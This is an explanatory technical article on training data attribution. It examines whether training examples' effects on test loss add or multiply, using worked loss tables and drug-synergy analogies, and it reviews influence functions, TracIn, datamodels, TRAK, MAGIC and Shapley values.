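# Additive and multiplicative interaction between training examples

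## What it means for the effects of training examples to add or to multiply

A machine learning model learns from training examples, such as a photograph with its label, a question with its answer, or a page of text in which the model predicts each next word. Its behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In each step of training, a program runs the model on one example or a small batch, computes a number for how wrong the output is (the loss), and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. This is called a gradient step, and a training run consists of a great many of them. At any point, one can also measure the test loss, which is the loss on a single example or a whole evaluation set held out from training.

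Training data attribution tries to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) frames the task as the counterfactual question of how a prediction would change if someone altered or removed a particular example. Most methods give each training example an influence score, a single number that estimates its effect on the test loss. *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) calls an example that lowers the test loss a proponent and one that raises it an opponent.

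Influence is additive if a training example changes the test loss by a fixed amount, whatever else the model trains on. Only then can a single number describe how much the example changes the loss. The simplest alternative is multiplicative influence, where the example multiplies the current loss by a fixed factor. An example that halves the loss removes 50 from a loss of 100 but only 5 from a loss of 10, so its absolute effect depends on how much the other examples have already reduced the loss.

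### Four losses

Suppose someone trains four models on the same data, except that one also gets example A, one gets example B, one gets both, and one gets neither. Their test losses are L(A), L(B), L(both) and L(neither).

| How A and B combine | L(neither) | L(A) | L(B) | L(both) | Additive contrast | Ratio contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effects multiply | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
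| Full redundancy | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Complementarity | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | −7 | 1/8 |

The additive contrast is L(both) − L(A) − L(B) + L(neither), which is the sum of the drops in loss from each example alone, minus the drop from having both. It is zero when the effects add. For two helpful examples, a positive value means redundancy, where together they lower the loss by less than the sum of their separate effects. A negative value means complementarity, which some papers call synergy, where together they lower it by more. The ratio contrast is L(both) × L(neither) / (L(A) × L(B)), and it equals 1 when the effects multiply.

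Both departures from additivity occur in real data. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) looked for interactions among the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images. They found redundancy between very similar images and synergy between images of different classes, which can together shape a decision boundary that neither would shape alone.

In the table, multiplying falls between adding and full redundancy, and this does not depend on the particular numbers. Let A multiply the loss by a and B by b, with both factors between 0 and 1. The additive contrast is then

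L(neither) × (ab − a − b + 1) = L(neither) × (1 − a)(1 − b).

Both brackets are positive, so the contrast is positive. Two helpful examples with multiplicative influence therefore always lower the loss by less than the sum of their separate effects. Multiplicative influence cannot produce the complementary case, because each example alone has a factor of 1, and multiplying the initial loss of 8 by both factors leaves it at 8 rather than 1. It can express redundancy of only one particular strength, which is less than full redundancy. If each of two examples halves the loss alone, both together leave a quarter of it, whereas fully redundant examples would leave half.

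The result is different if one of the examples is harmful. Suppose A halves the loss and B doubles it, so that the loss is 8 with neither example, 4 with A alone, 16 with B alone and 8 with both. A lowers the loss by 4 on its own and by 8 with B, because there is more loss to halve when B is included.

Adding effects can predict an impossible loss when the effects are large. If A and B each reduced the loss from 8 to 2, adding their effects would predict a loss of −4 for the pair, but the usual loss functions cannot go below zero.

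### Multiplying as a model of independence

Suppose an evaluation set has eight questions, each of which adds 1 to the loss until the model can answer it. Training on example A enables the model to answer four of them, and so does training on example B. If B covers the four that A missed, the loss falls to 0 and the effects add. If B covers the same four as A, training on B after A doesn't reduce the loss any further. If the overlap is random, B fixes on average half of the questions that A left, and a loss of 2 remains. Each example then halves the loss on average, so the effects multiply, as one would expect from two unrelated examples.

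Pharmacologists use the same rule for pairs of drugs and call it Bliss independence, after the biologist Chester Bliss. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* gives it in two equivalent forms. In the first, the fraction unaffected by the pair is the product of the fractions unaffected by each drug alone. In the second, the fraction affected by the pair is f1 + f2 − f1 × f2, where f1 and f2 are the fractions affected by each drug alone and f1 × f2 is the overlap. *Systems biology approaches for advancing the discovery of effective drug combinations* gives an example in which each drug alone holds tumour growth to 40% of the untreated level, so the rule predicts 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, for the pair. Less growth than that counts as synergy, and more counts as antagonism.

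Bliss also allowed the two susceptibilities to be correlated. *Drug Combinations* gives the joint effect as E1 + E2(1 − E1)(1 − r), where E1 is the effect of the stronger drug, E2 is the effect of the weaker one, and r is the correlation. The drugs act independently at r = 0, and at r = 1 the pair does no more than the stronger drug alone. If each effect is one half, as in the table of losses, the remaining loss is 2 at r = 0 and 4 at r = 1. The additive result of 0 would need r = −1, meaning that B affects exactly what A misses. On this view, additivity is a less neutral assumption than it looks, at least when the effects are large.

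Whether two effects count as interacting depends on the baseline used for "no interaction". *Analysis of drug combinations* compares baselines for two drugs that each achieve 25% of the maximum effect. The pair counts as synergistic above 50% if effects are expected to add, and above about 43% under Bliss independence. A combined effect of 47% is therefore synergistic under Bliss independence but less than additive. In the same example, a double dose of either drug alone brings the effect to 91%, so a pair can exceed both baselines and still do worse than a double dose of one drug. Anyone inclined to call training examples A and B complementary might therefore first check what a second copy of A would have done.

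The analogy is limited because Bliss independence applies only to effects between 0 and 1, as *Combination Cancer Therapy and Reference Models for Assessing Drug Synergy in Glioblastoma* points out. A training example can raise the loss above its starting value, which makes its factor greater than 1. The factors can still be multiplied, but one greater than 1 can't be interpreted as a probability.

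"Multiplicative" has another meaning in statistics that is easy to confuse with this one. A common way to test for interaction, which Berrington de González and Cox (2007) describe in *Interpretation of Interaction*, is to take a model that sums separate effects and add a product x1x2 to it. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, do the same for training data, with variables that equal 1 when a group of examples is in the training set and 0 when it is not. For two examples the model has the form

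c + cA·zA + cB·zB + cAB·zA·zB,

and the product term is active only when both are present. Its coefficient cAB equals the additive contrast: 0, 2, 4 and −7 in the four cases above. It can take either sign, so a product term can represent complementarity, which multiplicative influence cannot. Multiplicative influence pins the same coefficient to L(neither) × (1 − a)(1 − b) and leaves nothing to fit.

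### The verdict depends on the scale

The base-2 logarithms of the losses 8, 4, 4 and 2 are 3, 2, 2 and 1. On this scale, each example lowers the loss by 1 and the pair lowers it by 2, so the effects add. In general, the logarithm of the ratio contrast equals the additive contrast of the log losses. Whether effects add or multiply therefore depends partly on the scale on which the loss is measured.

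Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) give an everyday example in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. On a 100 km trip, the same 10 km/h increase in speed saves 30 minutes when going from 40 to 50 km/h, but only about 14 minutes when going from 60 to 70 km/h.

The additive and ratio contrasts can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair. If L(both) in the multiplying case is 1 instead of 2, the additive contrast is 1, so the pair is redundant by the definition above. But the ratio contrast is 1/2, so by that measure the pair does better than two independent examples should.

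Berrington de González and Cox discuss an epidemiological study of lung cancer in which the relative risk was 21.7 for smokers without asbestos exposure, 10.2 for people who did not currently smoke but had an asbestos exposure of at least 2.5 fibre-years (a measure of cumulative dose), and 43.1 for smokers with that exposure. Adding the two effects predicts 30.9 for the last group, and multiplying them predicts 221.3. The observed risk was significantly below the multiplicative prediction but not significantly different from the additive one. This can be described as additive effects on the additive scale or as a negative interaction on the multiplicative scale. Berrington de González and Cox see no way to choose between these descriptions, because biological information that would favour either scale is rarely available. However, the investigators wanted to know whether asbestos workers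 needed special help to give up smoking, and for that question the relevant quantity is the absolute increase in risk. Similarly, someone deciding whether to buy a dataset cares about the absolute reduction in their model's loss.

Before taking logarithms of test losses, an analyst has to subtract the floor, which is the loss that remains however good the model is, because text and labels are not fully predictable. Suppose the floor is 3 and the four losses are 11, 7, 7 and 5. Above the floor they are 8, 4, 4 and 2, so each example halves the loss and the effects multiply exactly, yet the ratio contrast of the raw losses is 55/49, or about 1.12. If the analyst guesses a floor of 4 instead, the ratio is 7/9, or about 0.78, and the pair appears to lower the loss more than multiplying the separate effects would predict. The additive contrast is 2 throughout, since a constant added to all four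 losses cancels out. Berrington de González and Cox briefly mention such shifts when they list the usual rescalings, logarithms and powers "occasionally with a translated origin". The shift needs care with losses because few people know the floor for their own test set.

A pass/fail score can create an interaction even when the loss follows a simple rule. In the earlier example, the loss is 8 with neither training example, 4 with either one and 2 with both. If an answer counts as correct when the loss is below 3, only the model trained on both examples passes, which looks like complementarity. If the threshold is 5, either example is enough, which looks like full redundancy. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* lists binary outcomes, and scales with floors and ceilings, among the situations in which interactions can appear or disappear depending on the scale. Attribution research does use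 such scores. For instance, part of the analysis by Heidari and colleagues concerns questions that a model answers correctly if and only if its training data included every group it needed.

Butler and colleagues measured interactions on another scale, the margin, which is the model's raw score for the right class minus its highest score for a wrong one. With only two classes, the usual classification loss is log(1 + e^(−m)) for a margin m. Raising the margin from −4 to −3 lowers this loss by about 1, from 4.02 to 3.05. Raising it from 3 to 4 multiplies the loss by about 0.37, from 0.049 to 0.018. So examples whose effects add in the margin look additive in the loss while the model is badly wrong and multiplicative once it is mostly right, and two researchers studying the same examples at different stages of training could reach different conclusions about how their effects combine.

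### Interactions that no rescaling removes

Some interactions depend on the choice of scale, and others do not. Psychologists take this distinction from Loftus (1978), *On interpretation of interactions*. An interaction is removable if some monotone rescaling, one that stretches or squeezes the scale but keeps values in the same order, makes the effects add. Multiplicative interactions are removable because taking the logarithm turns multiplication into addition.

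The clearest interaction that rescaling cannot remove occurs when an example helps in one context and harms in another. Suppose the loss is 8 with neither example, 4 with A, 6 with B and 5 with both. B might teach a rule of thumb that helps a model that has learned nothing yet but misleads one that has learned the exact rule from A. B lowers the loss from 8 to 6 but raises it from 4 to 5, and no order-preserving rescaling turns a rise into a fall. Neither additive nor multiplicative influence can produce this pattern, because under both, B always changes the loss in the same direction. Berrington de González and Cox give a medical example from a large British study, in which one form of hormone replacement was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight (relative risk 1.54) and a lower risk in obese women (0.67).

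Under full redundancy, B has exactly no effect once A is present, and in the complementary case it has exactly no effect until A is present. A strictly monotone rescaling cannot make a zero effect non-zero, so in theory neither interaction is removable. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such cases "borderline nonremovable" because the classification depends on an exact equality, which is hard to establish by measurement. Retraining experiments are poorly suited to establishing one because the effect of removing a single example is highly sensitive to the randomness of retraining, as *Under the Influence* (2026) notes. A small change in the values can also make the interaction removable. If 8, 8, 8, 1 becomes 8, 7.9, 7.9, 1, a rescaling can remove the interaction by making the step from 8 to 7.9 as long as the step from 7.9 to 1.

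Nobody would want to use that scale, so calling an interaction "removable" does not mean it is unreal. Berrington de González and Cox warn against choosing a scale that is hard to interpret just to achieve additivity. They add that accepting only reversals as evidence of interaction could lead someone to overlook interesting and important interactions.

If each of two training examples helps both alone and when the other is present, some rescaling of the loss always makes their effects add, so finding one proves little. The claim that the effects of training examples multiply is much stronger, and an experiment can refute it, because a single rescaling, the logarithm of the loss above its floor, would have to make the effects add for every pair.

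### Adding or removing, one step or a whole run, which examples or in what order

People who disagree about whether two training examples interact are often talking about different experiments. One can measure the effect of example A by adding it to a model that has seen neither A nor B, or by removing it from a model that has seen both.

| How A and B combine | Drop in loss from adding A to neither | Rise from removing A from both | Rises from removing A and removing B, summed | Rise from removing both together |
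|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Effects multiply | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Full redundancy | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Complementarity | 0 | 7 | 14 | 7 |

Measuring an example's effect by adding it gives the same result as measuring it by removing it only when the effects add, and the difference between the two measurements equals the additive contrast. Under full redundancy, removing either example alone loses nothing, but removing both loses 4. Leave-one-out retraining, which drops one example at a time, can therefore miss the effect of a group, a weakness that *Under the Influence* also mentions. Leave-group-out retraining drops the whole group and measures the change directly. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) treats that change in test loss as a natural ground truth, and observes that ranking examples by separate scores ignores their interactions.

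When training examples are redundant, summing the effects of removing each one alone underestimates the effect of removing them all, while summing the effects of adding each one alone overestimates the effect of adding them all. This explains an apparent contradiction in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), where Heo, Yun and colleagues write in one place that summed scores overestimate the effect of near-duplicates and in another that they underestimate it. The first remark is about adding the examples and the second about retraining without them. Approximate methods can miss this difference. *CUPID* (2025), which selects training data for robots, defines both "add-one-in" and leave-one-out influence and estimates them with the same formula, up to a change of sign. Heo and colleagues show that a more exact estimate would have to flip the sign of the individual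 effects when going from removal to addition, but leave the interaction between examples unchanged.

The length of training matters as well. The four losses above come from finished runs, while other work, such as the simulator of Guu and colleagues, concerns single gradient steps. That simulator assigns each example a per-step factor and a per-step amount. Over one step the two laws can be almost impossible to tell apart, so even good evidence that effects add over a step is weak evidence that they add over a whole run. Suppose every step removes 1% of the loss. After two steps, multiplying leaves 98.01% of the original loss, and subtracting 1% of the original each time leaves 98%. After a hundred steps, multiplying leaves 36.6% and subtracting leaves nothing.

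Guu and colleagues illustrate multiplicative influence with two examples that each halve the loss, taking it from 100 to 50 and then to 25. Whichever example comes first removes 50 and the other removes 25, so the credit each gets depends on the order, but the final loss does not. The final loss can depend on the order only if some examples multiply the loss and others change it by a fixed amount. For example, halving 100 and then subtracting 10 gives 40, while subtracting 10 first and then halving gives 45. A table of four losses can't show this difference because it has only one entry for a model trained on both examples.

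## Why common attribution methods add up individual scores

The vast majority of attribution methods estimate the effect of a group of training examples by adding up its members' influence scores, although not always by explicit choice (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023, *TRAK*). Some researchers fit a sum directly to the results of many training runs. Others use a first-order approximation, which replaces a curve with its tangent and therefore produces a sum. The two kinds of score can differ and go wrong in different ways, because a tangent is accurate only near the point where it touches the curve, while a fitted sum balances errors across all the training sets used to fit it.

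### Influence functions

Influence functions come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. The idea is to change the weight of a training example slightly instead of removing it. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z of a model with parameters θ, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over n training examples. If one example z gets an extra weight ε, the minimum moves to the parameters θ̂(ε) at which the gradient of the reweighted loss is zero:

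(1/n) Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε and setting ε to 0 gives

H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and therefore dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Koh and Liang interpret it as the "resistance" of the other training points to the change. Each example has weight 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. By the chain rule, the estimated rise in test loss from removing z is

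(1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

A group's score uses the sum of its members' gradients in place of ∇L(z, θ̂), so it equals the sum of their individual scores. Heo and colleagues point out that this calculation relies on two linear approximations, one for how the parameters respond to the training examples' weights and one for how the test loss responds to the parameters. Additivity comes from these approximations, so the actual effects of retraining need not add up.

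Even a very simple model shows the difference. Suppose the training data are 100 numbers with mean 0, the model has one parameter, and the loss on each number is half its squared distance from that parameter. The best parameter is then the mean. Two of the numbers, A and B, are both 10, and the test value is 1. The influence estimate is that removing A raises the test loss by 0.100, so removing both A and B raises it by 0.200. Exact retraining gives increases of 0.106 and 0.225, and the second is more than twice the first. Both approximations contribute to the error. The mean moves further than predicted because each remaining number counts for more, and the test loss curves upwards. The error in the predicted shift of the mean depends only on the fraction of the data removed. Removing a hundredth of the numbers makes the predicted shift 1% too small, and removing half makes it half the true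 shift.

An example's influence score depends on the entire training set, because θ̂ and H do. For instance, A's score will usually be lower if the data already contain a near-duplicate of A. Influence functions therefore treat influence as additive only for small changes to the current training set, which is a weaker claim than additive influence as defined earlier.

The scores also depend on the test loss. In Koh and Liang's formula for logistic regression, one factor is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label of the test example. When this probability is small, it almost equals the test loss, so a training example's score shrinks roughly in proportion to the loss, as it would if the example's influence were multiplicative. But the formula evaluates this factor once, for the fully trained model, and adding up scores keeps it fixed even though removing examples changes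 the test loss.

### TracIn

Pruthi, Liu, Kale and Sundararajan (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, derive scores from the whole course of training instead of its end point. In the idealised version of their method, TracIn, each step uses one example and gets the model from parameters w_t to w_{t+1}. TracIn credits the resulting change in the loss ℓ on a test example z′ to the training example used at that step:

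score(z) = Σ [ℓ(w_t, z′) − ℓ(w_{t+1}, z′)], summed over the steps t that use z.

When we add up the scores of all training examples, the intermediate losses cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves the initial loss minus the final loss, so the scores sum exactly to the total reduction in test loss.

This involves no approximation and no assumption about how examples interact, but it describes only the run that took place. In the earlier case from Guu and colleagues, where two examples each halve a loss of 100, TracIn gives the first a score of 50 and the second a score of 25, which correctly add up to the total drop of 75. But removing the first example would raise the final loss from 25 to 50, an increase of only half that example's score. So even when the scores add up to the exact total for the whole training set, they may not give the effect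 of removing part of it.

The practical version uses a first-order approximation. A gradient step on z with step size η moves the parameters by −η∇ℓ(w_t, z), which lowers the test loss by approximately

η ∇ℓ(w_t, z′) · ∇ℓ(w_t, z).

The dot product is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and training on z then lowers the loss on z′ too. The approximation also makes it possible to divide a batch's effect among its examples. The batch gradient is the average of their gradients, so the dot product splits into one term per example, whereas there is no obvious way to divide the exact change in loss.

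Replaying every step of a long run would be too expensive, so Pruthi and colleagues use checkpoints, copies of the parameters that developers save at intervals during training:

TracInCP(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(w_{tᵢ}, z) · ∇ℓ(w_{tᵢ}, z′).

Here w_{tᵢ} are the parameters at checkpoint i, and ηᵢ is the step size in the interval before that checkpoint. The formula treats each example as if training used it exactly once per interval.

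For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the first-order estimates had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss at individual steps, so linearising a single step does little harm in this case. However, TracIn does not account for interactions between steps. It uses the gradients from the original run throughout, even though removing z would change the parameters at every later step, and therefore the later gradients of all the other examples.

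### Linear datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, make additivity an explicit choice. They train many models on random subsets of the training data, record each model's output on one test example, and fit a linear regression:

predicted output = θ₀ + Σᵢ θᵢ · 1[example i is in the subset].

Each training example gets one coefficient. A given prediction probably depends on only part of the data, so a penalty on the size of the coefficients pushes many of them to zero. For CIFAR-10, the coefficients were fitted to the outputs of 300,000 classifiers, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 training images. The fitted sums' predictions for new random subsets had a correlation above 0.99 with the average outputs of models trained on those subsets.

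A coefficient in such a regression is an average effect over contexts. In the multiplying case from the earlier table, with losses of 8, 4, 4 and 2, A lowers the loss by 4 without B and by 2 with B. If the four subsets are equally common, the regression (leaving out the penalty) gives A and B each a coefficient of −3. It predicts losses of 7.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 1.5, each off by only 0.5.

The average depends on how often the subsets include B. If they include it with probability p, A's coefficient is −4 + 2p, which is −3.8 for p = 0.1 and −2.2 for p = 0.9. Ilyas and colleagues describe the same effect for a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. Large subsets nearly always contain enough similar photographs for the model to do well, so the regression may assign very little weight to any one of them even if their total effect is large. Smaller subsets sometimes omit a whole group of similar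 photographs, and the regression spreads the group's effect over its members. This dependence on subset size is a sign of interaction, because if the effects of examples added, the coefficients would be the same for every subset size, apart from noise and the penalty.

### TRAK and MAGIC

Training hundreds of thousands of models is impractical for large networks, so Park and colleagues developed TRAK to get comparable scores from far fewer. They replace the model's output with its linear approximation around the trained parameters, which turns the network into a logistic regression with gradients as inputs. After compressing the gradients with a random projection, they apply a standard formula for the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression. They then average over several models and set small scores to zero. In their tests, TRAK matched datamodels with less than a hundredth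 of the computation on average.

Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score to evaluate such methods. They add up the scores of the examples in each of 100 random subsets, train models on the same subsets, and compute the rank correlation between the sums and the models' outputs. Because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, it is a poor test of whether effects add or multiply. If effects multiply exactly, they add on the log scale, and taking logarithms does not change the order of the subsets. Scores on that scale would achieve a perfect rank correlation, even though no sum of scores would equal the losses themselves.

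Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, return to influence functions but differentiate through the entire training run. Their method fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that the final test loss is a definite function f of the vector w of example weights. It then computes the exact gradient of f at the point where all weights are 1 and predicts

f(w) ≈ f(1) + ∇f(1) · (w − 1).

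Unlike TracIn, this gradient includes how a change at one step affects all later steps. But it still gives a linear approximation, so the predicted effect of removing several examples is again the sum of their predicted individual effects.

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared the losses predicted by their method, MAGIC, with those of retrained networks. The rank correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicts the loss on the right scale without rescaling. Since MAGIC and the older methods both add up individual scores, additivity cannot explain the gap. The older methods' main weakness on removals of this kind was poor individual scores. But a random 1% of the data will rarely include most of a group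 of similar images, so the test provides little evidence about the groups for which one would expect a sum to fail.

The result also requires a smooth training procedure, meaning that a small change in the examples' weights changes the gradient ∇f only slightly. Doubling a small change in an example's weight should then roughly double the change in loss. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, but modified versions often are.

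### Predicting a margin or a logit instead of the loss

Ilyas and colleagues fit datamodels to a classifier's margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class. Neither datamodels nor TRAK normally predict the classifier's loss. Ilyas and colleagues decided against predicting whether each answer was right or wrong, partly because the models were either always right or always wrong on more than 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images, which left no variation for a regression to explain. To compare other outputs, including the loss and the probability of the correct class, they trained 200 models on the same subset and checked whether the random variation in each output followed a normal distribution, as in the ideal case for linear regression. Only the margin passed. They describe this test as a heuristic that is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good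 fit.

TRAK adds up individual scores because doing so is mathematically convenient. Park and colleagues use the logit f = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability assigned to the correct class. The usual classification loss, −log p, then equals log(1 + e^(−f)), which is the loss function of a logistic regression. If f is roughly linear in the model's parameters, their formula for the effect of leaving out an example applies. A linear approximation of the loss itself would ignore that the loss is a curved function of f.

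As described earlier, effects that add on a scale like the margin combine almost multiplicatively on the loss once the model is mostly right. The success of datamodels and TRAK is therefore not evidence that training examples have additive effects on the test loss.

### What the sum saves, and when it is accurate

A training set of n examples has 2ⁿ subsets. For CIFAR-10, that number has more than 15,000 digits, while an additive method needs only 50,000 scores per test example. Including only pairwise interactions would still require about 1.25 billion interaction terms.

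Adding scores also makes it easy to search for influential groups. There are about 2.7 × 10⁴⁰ ways to choose ten images from 50,000, and if the images can interact in arbitrary ways, there is no general shortcut for finding the ten with the greatest joint effect. If the scores add, those ten are the images with the highest scores. As *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* notes, one can compute the scores once for each test example and reuse them for groups of any size. Ilyas and colleagues used this shortcut to look for small groups of training images on which a prediction depends, then checked the results by retraining models without those images. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 training images was enough to make the models misclassify the test image.

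The sum's accuracy depends on the size of the second-order terms that a tangent leaves out. Suppose removing any one of k similar examples changes the loss by a, and each pair contributes an interaction of c. The individual effects sum to ka, but the interactions add ck(k − 1)/2, so the relative error grows with the size of the group. A sum therefore works best for small groups whose removal barely moves the parameters. It can also work for larger groups if their positive and negative interactions cancel.

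Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that influence estimates for groups correlated well with the actual effects even when the errors were large, but they also showed that this correlation is not guaranteed. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) proposed second-order corrections in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* because the first-order approximation can be inaccurate for groups.

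### Why agreement on single removals is not a test of additivity

Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, worked out how fitted sums relate to influence functions. They call a fitted sum a linear surrogate, and their units are whole training tasks, though the mathematics is the same for single examples. Each training set includes each unit independently with probability p. Let g be the gradient of the test loss with respect to the units' weights when all are included, and let M be the matrix of second derivatives, whose entry Mᵢⱼ measures the interaction between units i and j. Apart from sampling error and third-order terms, the surrogate's coefficients are

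β ≈ g + (p − 1) M·1 + ((1 − 2p)/2) diag(M),

where M·1 is the vector of row sums of M. The influence function is g itself, so the two methods agree if M is close to zero. The formula also reproduces the coefficient of −4 + 2p from the example in which A and B multiply. If a product term interpolates between the four losses there, A has a gradient of −2 when both examples are included, its interaction with B is 2, and the diagonal entries are zero.

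Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a binary classification problem in which the first-order approximation holds. They removed training examples one at a time, retrained, and compared the effects with the scores from the linear surrogate and from influence functions. The correlation with the effect of retraining was 0.98 for the linear surrogate and 0.97 for influence functions, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.96 with each other. Koh and Liang had also found a close match on single removals, using logistic regression on handwritten digits.

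Removing one example at a time is a good test of individual scores, but it does not test whether the scores add. There are n scores and n single removals, so a method can match every removal however the examples interact. If A and B are fully redundant, for instance, a method that scores both at zero is right about removing either one, but it wrongly predicts no change when both are removed. Only an experiment that removes several examples together can reveal this error.

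The agreement of the linear surrogate is slightly more informative, because its coefficients come from models trained without many of the examples. Strong and irregular interactions would make those coefficients differ from the effects of single removals. But a correlation of 0.98 is still compatible with multiplicative rather than additive influence, because multiplicative influence can scale the coefficients by a common factor, which doesn't change the correlation. Suppose 100 examples each reduce the current loss by about 1%, with slight variations. The surrogate's coefficients at p = 1/2 would then be about 1.6 times as large as the effects of single removals, yet almost perfectly correlated with them. The 100 single-removal effects would add up to about 37% of the initial loss, but removing all 100 examples would raise the loss by about 63% of the initial loss.

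### Shapley values divide a total

Shapley values also add up, but for a different reason. They come from cooperative game theory, which uses them to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a version for data in which the training examples are the players and the payoff is how well a model trained on them fits the test data. To calculate an example's Shapley value, one adds the examples to the training set in some order, records how much adding that example changes the payoff, and averages over all possible orders. In any one order, the changes from all the examples add up to the total change in payoff, so the averages do too.

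Here are the results for the four cases from the earlier table, with the reduction in loss as the payoff.

| How A and B combine | Shapley value of each | Sum of the two values | Actual drop from both | Actual drop from A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Effects multiply | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Full redundancy | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Complementarity | 3.5 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The values always sum to the drop from both examples, but A's value equals the drop from A alone only when the effects add. When A and B are fully redundant, they share the credit for a drop that either would produce alone. In the complementary case, A gets half the credit even though it has no effect without B.

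Shapley values take additivity as an axiom, as Park and colleagues say, but the axiom is about adding payoffs. If the payoff is the sum of two quantities, such as the reductions in loss on two test examples, a training example's value is the sum of its values for each quantity. The axiom does not require the effects of two training examples to add.

*Data Shapley* (2019) argues for Shapley values on grounds of fairness. Leave-one-out scores do not meet its conditions for an equitable valuation, and they would be zero for both examples if the two were fully redundant. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) notes that the Shapley value is the only one that satisfies a particular set of axioms. These are reasons to use Shapley values to divide a payment between the owners of A and B. But if the owner of B withdraws their data, we cannot tell from A's Shapley value how well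 a model trained on A alone will do.

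## How examples interact when a linear model learns by gradient descent

For a linear model with squared loss, one can calculate the exact effect of any sequence of training examples, including every interaction between them. Each example i has a feature vector φᵢ, a list of numbers that describe it, and the model's prediction is φᵢ·θ, the dot product of φᵢ with the parameters θ. The residual is the prediction minus the correct answer, and the loss is half the squared residual.

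### A training run as a product of matrices

Suppose first that the labels contain no noise, so that some parameters θ* give the correct answer for every example. Let e = θ − θ* be the parameter error. The residual on example i is then φᵢ·e, the gradient is φᵢ(φᵢ·e), and a step of size η changes the error to

e − ηφᵢ(φᵢ·e) = (I − ηφᵢφᵢᵀ) e,

where I is the identity matrix. Varre, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Last iterate convergence of SGD for Least-Squares in the Interpolation regime*, start from the same recursion. A step changes the error only along φᵢ and leaves it alone in every direction at right angles to φᵢ. A run of T steps multiplies the initial error by T such matrices:

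e_T = (I − ηφ_Tφ_Tᵀ) ⋯ (I − ηφ₁φ₁ᵀ) e₀.

For a step on A followed by a step on B, the product expands to

I − ηφ_Aφ_Aᵀ − ηφ_Bφ_Bᵀ + η²(φ_B·φ_A) φ_Bφ_Aᵀ.

The first three terms are the additive model, in which each example moves the parameters as far as it would alone. The last term is the interaction, which arises because the step on A changes the residual on B, and therefore the size of B's step. It contains the overlap φ_B·φ_A, so it is zero when the two feature vectors are orthogonal.

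In longer runs, two examples that do not interact as a pair can interact through a third. With a third example C, the expansion has a term containing (φ_C·φ_B)(φ_B·φ_A), which can be non-zero even if φ_A and φ_C are orthogonal.

Smaller steps don't remove the interactions if the run gets longer to compensate. Cutting the step size to a tenth makes each pairwise term a hundredth as large, but a run with ten times as many steps has about a hundred times as many pairs.

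### Identical examples

Suppose A, B and the test example are identical, and the step size is such that η times the squared length of the feature vector is 0.5. Each step then halves the residual, which goes from 10 to 5 to 2.5. The loss goes from 50 to 12.5 to 3.125, so influence is multiplicative here, with each step multiplying the loss by one quarter. The first step lowers the loss by 37.5, so adding that drop twice would predict a loss of −25. TracIn's first-order estimate would be even further off, because its estimated drop for the first step alone is 50, the entire loss.

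The multiplicative rule remains exact if the feature vectors are multiples of one another, although the factors then differ between examples.

### Orthogonal examples

Now let A and B have orthogonal feature vectors, and let the test example's feature vector be their sum, so that its residual is the sum of their residuals. Both residuals start at 5, and the step size is again chosen so that a step on either example halves that example's residual. Training on A and then on B takes the test residual from 10 to 7.5 to 5, so the effects on the model's output add exactly. The test loss goes from 50 to 28.125 to 12.5, and neither the additive nor the multiplicative rule predicts 12.5.

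| Training | Test residual | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither example | 10 | 50 |
| A alone, or B alone | 7.5 | 28.125 |
| A, then B | 5 | 12.5 |
| A, then a copy of A | 6.25 | 19.5 |
| Prediction from adding two drops in loss | | 6.25 |
| Prediction from multiplying two factors | | 15.8 |

The effects of A and B on the loss fail to add only because of the loss's shape. If A lowers the residual by a and B lowers it by b, and these effects add, the additive contrast of the squared loss is a × b. Here it is 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, which equals the gap between the predicted and the actual loss.

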